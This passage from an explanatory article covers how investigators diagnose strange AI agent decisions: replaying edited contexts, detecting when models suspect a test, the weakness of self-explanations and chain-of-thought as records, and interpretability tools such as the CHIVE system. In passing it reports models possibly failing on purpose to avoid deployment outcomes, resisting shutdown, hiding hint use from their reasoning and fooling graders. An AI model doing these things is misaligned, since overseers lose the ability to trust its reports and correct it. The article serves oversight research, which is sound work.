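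Both edits may have weakened the threat. A longer document makes it easier to overlook, and marking a passage as removed may make it seem less serious, so even a model that wanted to preserve itself might have reacted less in both cases. A third edit could keep the threat as prominent as before and add a plain sentence asking the model to do its best. If deliberate failure also disappeared then, confusion would be a much stronger explanation, although a model might follow the request despite wanting to be deployed.

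Researchers disagree in the same way about reports that models resist being shut down. Some argue that conflicting instructions explain the resistance, so the reports are little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. Others reply that a model may still have reasons to avoid shutdown even when a clear instruction outweighs them.

### When the model suspects a test

An edit can also change whether the model thinks it is being tested. Suppose that adding a neat figure for lost orders makes the shop's context look like an exam question. In 40% of the edited replays, the agent suspects a test and keeps support to be safe. In the rest, it cuts support 90% of the time, as before. The overall rate of cutting support falls from 90% to 54%, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the figure itself persuaded the agent.

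Leaving out the suspicious runs would expose the mistake, because the rate in the remaining runs is still 90%. Singh and Kroiz did this for the funding email. Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost identically in those runs and in the others. Singh and Kroiz believe the model only noticed that the setting was artificial, and didn't work out what the test measured and adjust its behaviour to it.

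This is reassuring but incomplete, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and counting its written remarks would miss those runs. Excluding runs can also distort a comparison if an edit changes which runs drop out, so it is safer to report the rates with and without the excluded runs.

Counting the runs in which the agent suspects a test also takes care. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, used language models as judges to look for signs that an agent saw the setting as an evaluation. The judges had to ignore words such as "test" and "scenario" when the agent used them about events inside the story, figures of speech such as "a test of my judgement", and suspicions that a colleague was testing the agent. They had to count remarks about how the simulation worked, such as a clock that moved strangely slowly. The shop's replays could prompt similar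 remarks, for example if the saved bank balance is the same every time the agent checks it.

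## What the model's explanation, reasoning and internal activity reveal

Counterfactual tests need a saved context and dozens of replays, whereas asking an agent why it did something takes one message. The investor Matt Smith tried asking in November 2026, after 72 eggs arrived at his house. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the exchange from a screenshot Smith posted.

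The agent confirmed that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in an online shopping cart, which Smith had then checked out himself. When he demanded an explanation, it replied that it had no good answer and could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in his photo of a shopping list. When Smith pointed out that the list had no such line, the agent withdrew its explanation and said it had added the eggs "without any reason".

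The reply about the missing note is the most useful of these because it describes something the agent could check. The misread line was a guess. The final answer sounds more honest but has no better support, since something must have made eggs a likely item, perhaps an earlier order, a list of favourites on the shop's page or a habit from training.

### Why a later answer is not a record

Sampling an action leaves no record of a reason. When somebody asks for one later, the model produces new text from a different context:

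choice: P(action | context before the action)

explanation: P(answer | transcript so far, question)

The second distribution gives more probability to answers that plausibly follow such a question. In training text, people who complain about a wrong order are often told that somebody misread something. The question can also imply a mistake, as "Why on earth did you buy 72 eggs?" does, which makes an apology likely even if the list did include eggs.

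The model's explanation can still be informative. When the same network reads the same transcript, it probably recomputes some of the internal activity that led to the choice, and its explanation could draw on that. But the transcript may be incomplete, because some software removes earlier reasoning from the context. If the operator has since changed models, the new model is explaining a choice it didn't make.

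Asking the same question repeatedly shows how much the explanation varies by chance. Suppose the owner of the invented shop asks the agent 30 times, from the same transcript, why it cut customer support. If it cites wages in 14 answers, the monthly target in 9 and a quiet inbox in 7, an owner who had asked only once would have been too confident in the answer. Even if all 30 answers matched, they could be wrong, because the agent may give the same plausible story each time.

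### Predicting what would have changed the decision

An explanation is easier to check if it includes a prediction, such as "I would have kept support if it brought in more than £900 a month." *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether models can predict their own answers in this way. A model answered a question, then rewrote the question so that its answer would change to a stated target. The researchers then gave it the rewritten question to see whether it gave the target answer.

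In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It changed one starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

The test covered seven models with up to 70 billion parameters. On maths problems, their rewritten versions produced the target 0% to 13% of the time in a new conversation, and 17% to 86% of the time when the earlier conversation was still in the context. One Mistral model went from 0% to 86%. If an owner tests an agent's explanation in the conversation where the agent gave it, agreement may therefore be weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

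The maths results probably exaggerate the problem. The models had to answer without showing any working, so some of the failures may be bad arithmetic rather than poor self-knowledge. With film reviews, where they only had to turn a positive review negative or a negative one positive, six of the seven models succeeded at least 84% of the time.

But a successful rewrite can be uninformative if it changes too much. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, 2025) measured this with seven models and three small datasets, including one on heart disease. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every case in a dataset, so they knew how small a change would have been enough. When they asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was often much larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest such change,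 the models usually suggested one that was too small to work.

In the shop, "I would have kept support if it saved £50,000 of orders a month" is almost certainly true but useless to the owner. "I would have kept it if it saved £901" would be useful, if correct. Mayne found no sign in the models' reasoning that they tried to predict their own behaviour, and prompting them to do so made almost no difference. The proposed explanation is that training rewards models for knowing about the world but hardly ever for knowing about themselves.

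### When self-explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, make and explain yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave. Five other models then predicted how each of the 18 would judge a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original judgement. The similar cases mostly came from real datasets and differed from the originals in at most two features. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases.

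Their score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it removes 30% of the errors. In the experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and removed 11% to 37% of the errors.

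Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Errors removed by the model's own explanation | Errors removed by another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
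| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than another model's in every family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings. But the advantage is small, since another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. A capable outsider could therefore have written most of the useful content after seeing only the question and the answer.

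About 5% to 15% of each model's explanations left all five predictors wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

These results are consistent with the failed rewrites. Someone who learns that a model gives blood pressure a lot of weight can predict many of its judgements without knowing the exact reading at which they change. The rewriting tests required that exact reading. The gain is also an average, so an explanation can still be wrong about a single decision, such as one about a delivery of eggs.

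How much explanations help also depends on the type of decision. The patients and employees were presented as lists of features, which the models probably judged by familiar criteria. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on unexpected choices and mistakes in open-ended tasks. In that test, explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. A strange decision in a shop is more like those cases than like a judgement on a list of patient features, so the more favourable result for patients and employees may not apply to it.

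### What the written reasoning adds

The model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so the chain of thought can't be an excuse made in response to a complaint, as a later explanation can. If the shop's agent writes "support brings in no revenue" and then cuts support, the owner has found a false statement that was in the context when the agent made the decision.

The reasoning may still leave out something that influenced the choice. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models followed misleading cues, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, without mentioning them.

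*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on whether models acknowledge the hints they use, and extends them to newer models. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

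Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. According to the model that judged the reasoning, 69.7% of these cases acknowledged the hint, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more open. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
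|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

An agent's context usually contains plenty of the kinds of material listed in the first two rows, such as its own past decisions and the owner's opinions. The agent's reasoning is therefore least likely to mention some of the influences that appear most often in its context.

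The percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its 2025 result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same reasoning put the overall rate at 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate at 98.9% instead of 68.3%. The study ran each question only once with each hint and once without, so some answers may have changed by chance, and the test would count those as unacknowledged hints.

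A rougher keyword check found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. But the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply to that request would not normally list what influenced it. Whatever the cause, an owner who reads only an agent's closing message will miss most of its reasoning. With many commercial models, the owner can see only a summary of that reasoning.

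A model's reasoning can also be misleading when nobody has planted a hint. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 runs.

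In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 runs, and in 27 its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peaceful description appeared in only 3 runs. The reasoning omitted the model's departure from the request rather than giving a false explanation for it.

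Some of a model's work may never appear in words. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many models become more accurate when given filler tokens, which add length but no information about the problem. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The extra tokens let the network do more computation, but reading them would not show what it computed.

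### Three tools that read internal activity

If the text is incomplete, an investigator can try to read the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute at each token. Three tools turn these numbers into something a person can read:

- A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a small number of active features from a large learned set. Each feature has a label, such as "animals" or "polite refusal".
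- An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the model planning to recommend?"
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of a single activation.

These tools can find concepts that researchers did not choose in advance, which the probes used to study the belief-action gap cannot do. They have worked well in "auditing games", where researchers train a model to keep a secret and an investigator tries to discover it. For example, if a model has learned to hide a certain word, the investigator can look for concepts that are active just before its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation.

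In ordinary cases, the cause of a strange decision is often something in the conversation, such as a number, a name or the order of a list. The investigator has to work out which of the many visible details mattered.

### How CHIVE tests an explanation

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to find such decisions and test their causes. It automates the procedure of editing a context and replaying it, in four steps:

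1. The system runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
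4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One investigation concerned a short piece of computer code:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With the inputs 10 and 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" are misleading because the code doesn't use them as a maximum and a minimum.

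| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both inputs "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the inputs really do | 73% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |

Renaming either input prevented most of the errors, so the combination of names was the main cause. Explaining the code in a comment barely helped. A shop could have the same problem if a column headed "profit" contained revenue, and a note at the bottom of the page might not fix it.

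The investigator's written report is less reliable than these measurements. The investigator wrote that it had refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code, even though asking for bugs had halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they score everything against the measured changes.

A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating models. The method edits only prompts, so unlike OpenAI's goblin investigation, it can't trace a behaviour to training.

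### Reading the transcript against reading the model

The researchers used CHIVE's experiments to test the three tools. A predictor model received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The right answer was yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15, and the researchers excluded cases in between. Some predictors could consult one of the tools up to five times.

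The table gives the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma 3 27B's prompts. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen edit that mattered a higher probability than a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
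| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning. Allowing more consultations didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 try to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

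The predictors did use what the tools gave them. In one case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on the video site Twitch. The user hadn't named a channel, and Gemma entered "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which it had copied from a default value in an unrelated tool's description. The natural-language autoencoder's output mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without this output, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in that default.

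The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs made the causal link explicit in 3 of 479 cases. These outputs also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

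### How far the negative result goes

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss the tools. Anyone who can run the model can measure the effect of an edit directly, so the test is only a proxy for cases where that is impossible. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, whereas a model that deliberately writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal signs of what it is doing.

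Developers also use the tools to try to find out what a model believed, such as whether it regarded a way around its permissions as legitimate. The answer can be valuable in itself, but the researchers point out that it often implies a prediction, in this example that the model would have behaved differently if it had seen the action as forbidden. They recommend treating such causal claims as only suggestive until an experiment supports them.

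The researchers also tested the common defence that the tools suggest explanations nobody would have considered. They checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed a cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of badly translated training examples. Given only a description of each behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 named the cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are a small sample, but they suggest that testing explanations is often harder than thinking of them.

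The experiment also barred predictors from changing the activations, since that would be close to running the model to get the answer. Changing the activations and observing the effect could therefore still reveal causes that reading them misses. A shop owner whose agent runs on a closed model usually can't access its activations, so the only evidence is the transcript and the replays.

### Models trained to predict their own changes

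CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to read their own transcripts and predict, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. They used about 37,000 examples for the small model and 40,000 for the large one.

They then tried questions about whether removing a hint would change the model's answer, a kind of question the training had not included. Removing the hint would change the answer in half of the test cases. The accuracies below are calculated from the error rates in the paper.

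| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam question | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam question | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the small model answered yes almost every time and the large one hardly ever did. Training improved both, but Opus 4.8, which had no training on these models, still did better in three of the four tests. On new CHIVE cases, the trained models roughly matched Opus 4.8.

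The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. These findings seem to conflict with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations. Another team found a similar advantage using hints and the same two models, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ.

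Training the models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. After training, Qwen3-8B's explanations cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. On the CHIVE cases, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific claims that were often wrong.

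The form of the question mattered even for a strong model. When the researchers asked Opus 4.8 why Qwen3-8B had agreed with a user, it named the user's opinion as the cause every time. When they asked whether removing the opinion would change the answer, it answered yes in 67% of the cases where removal did change the answer and 12% of the cases where it didn't. An owner who has only a transcript should ask a capable model about one specific change instead of asking why. For the eggs, the owner might ask whether the agent would still have added them without access to past orders. If the software saved the context, the owner could test this directly by running 30 replays without those orders.
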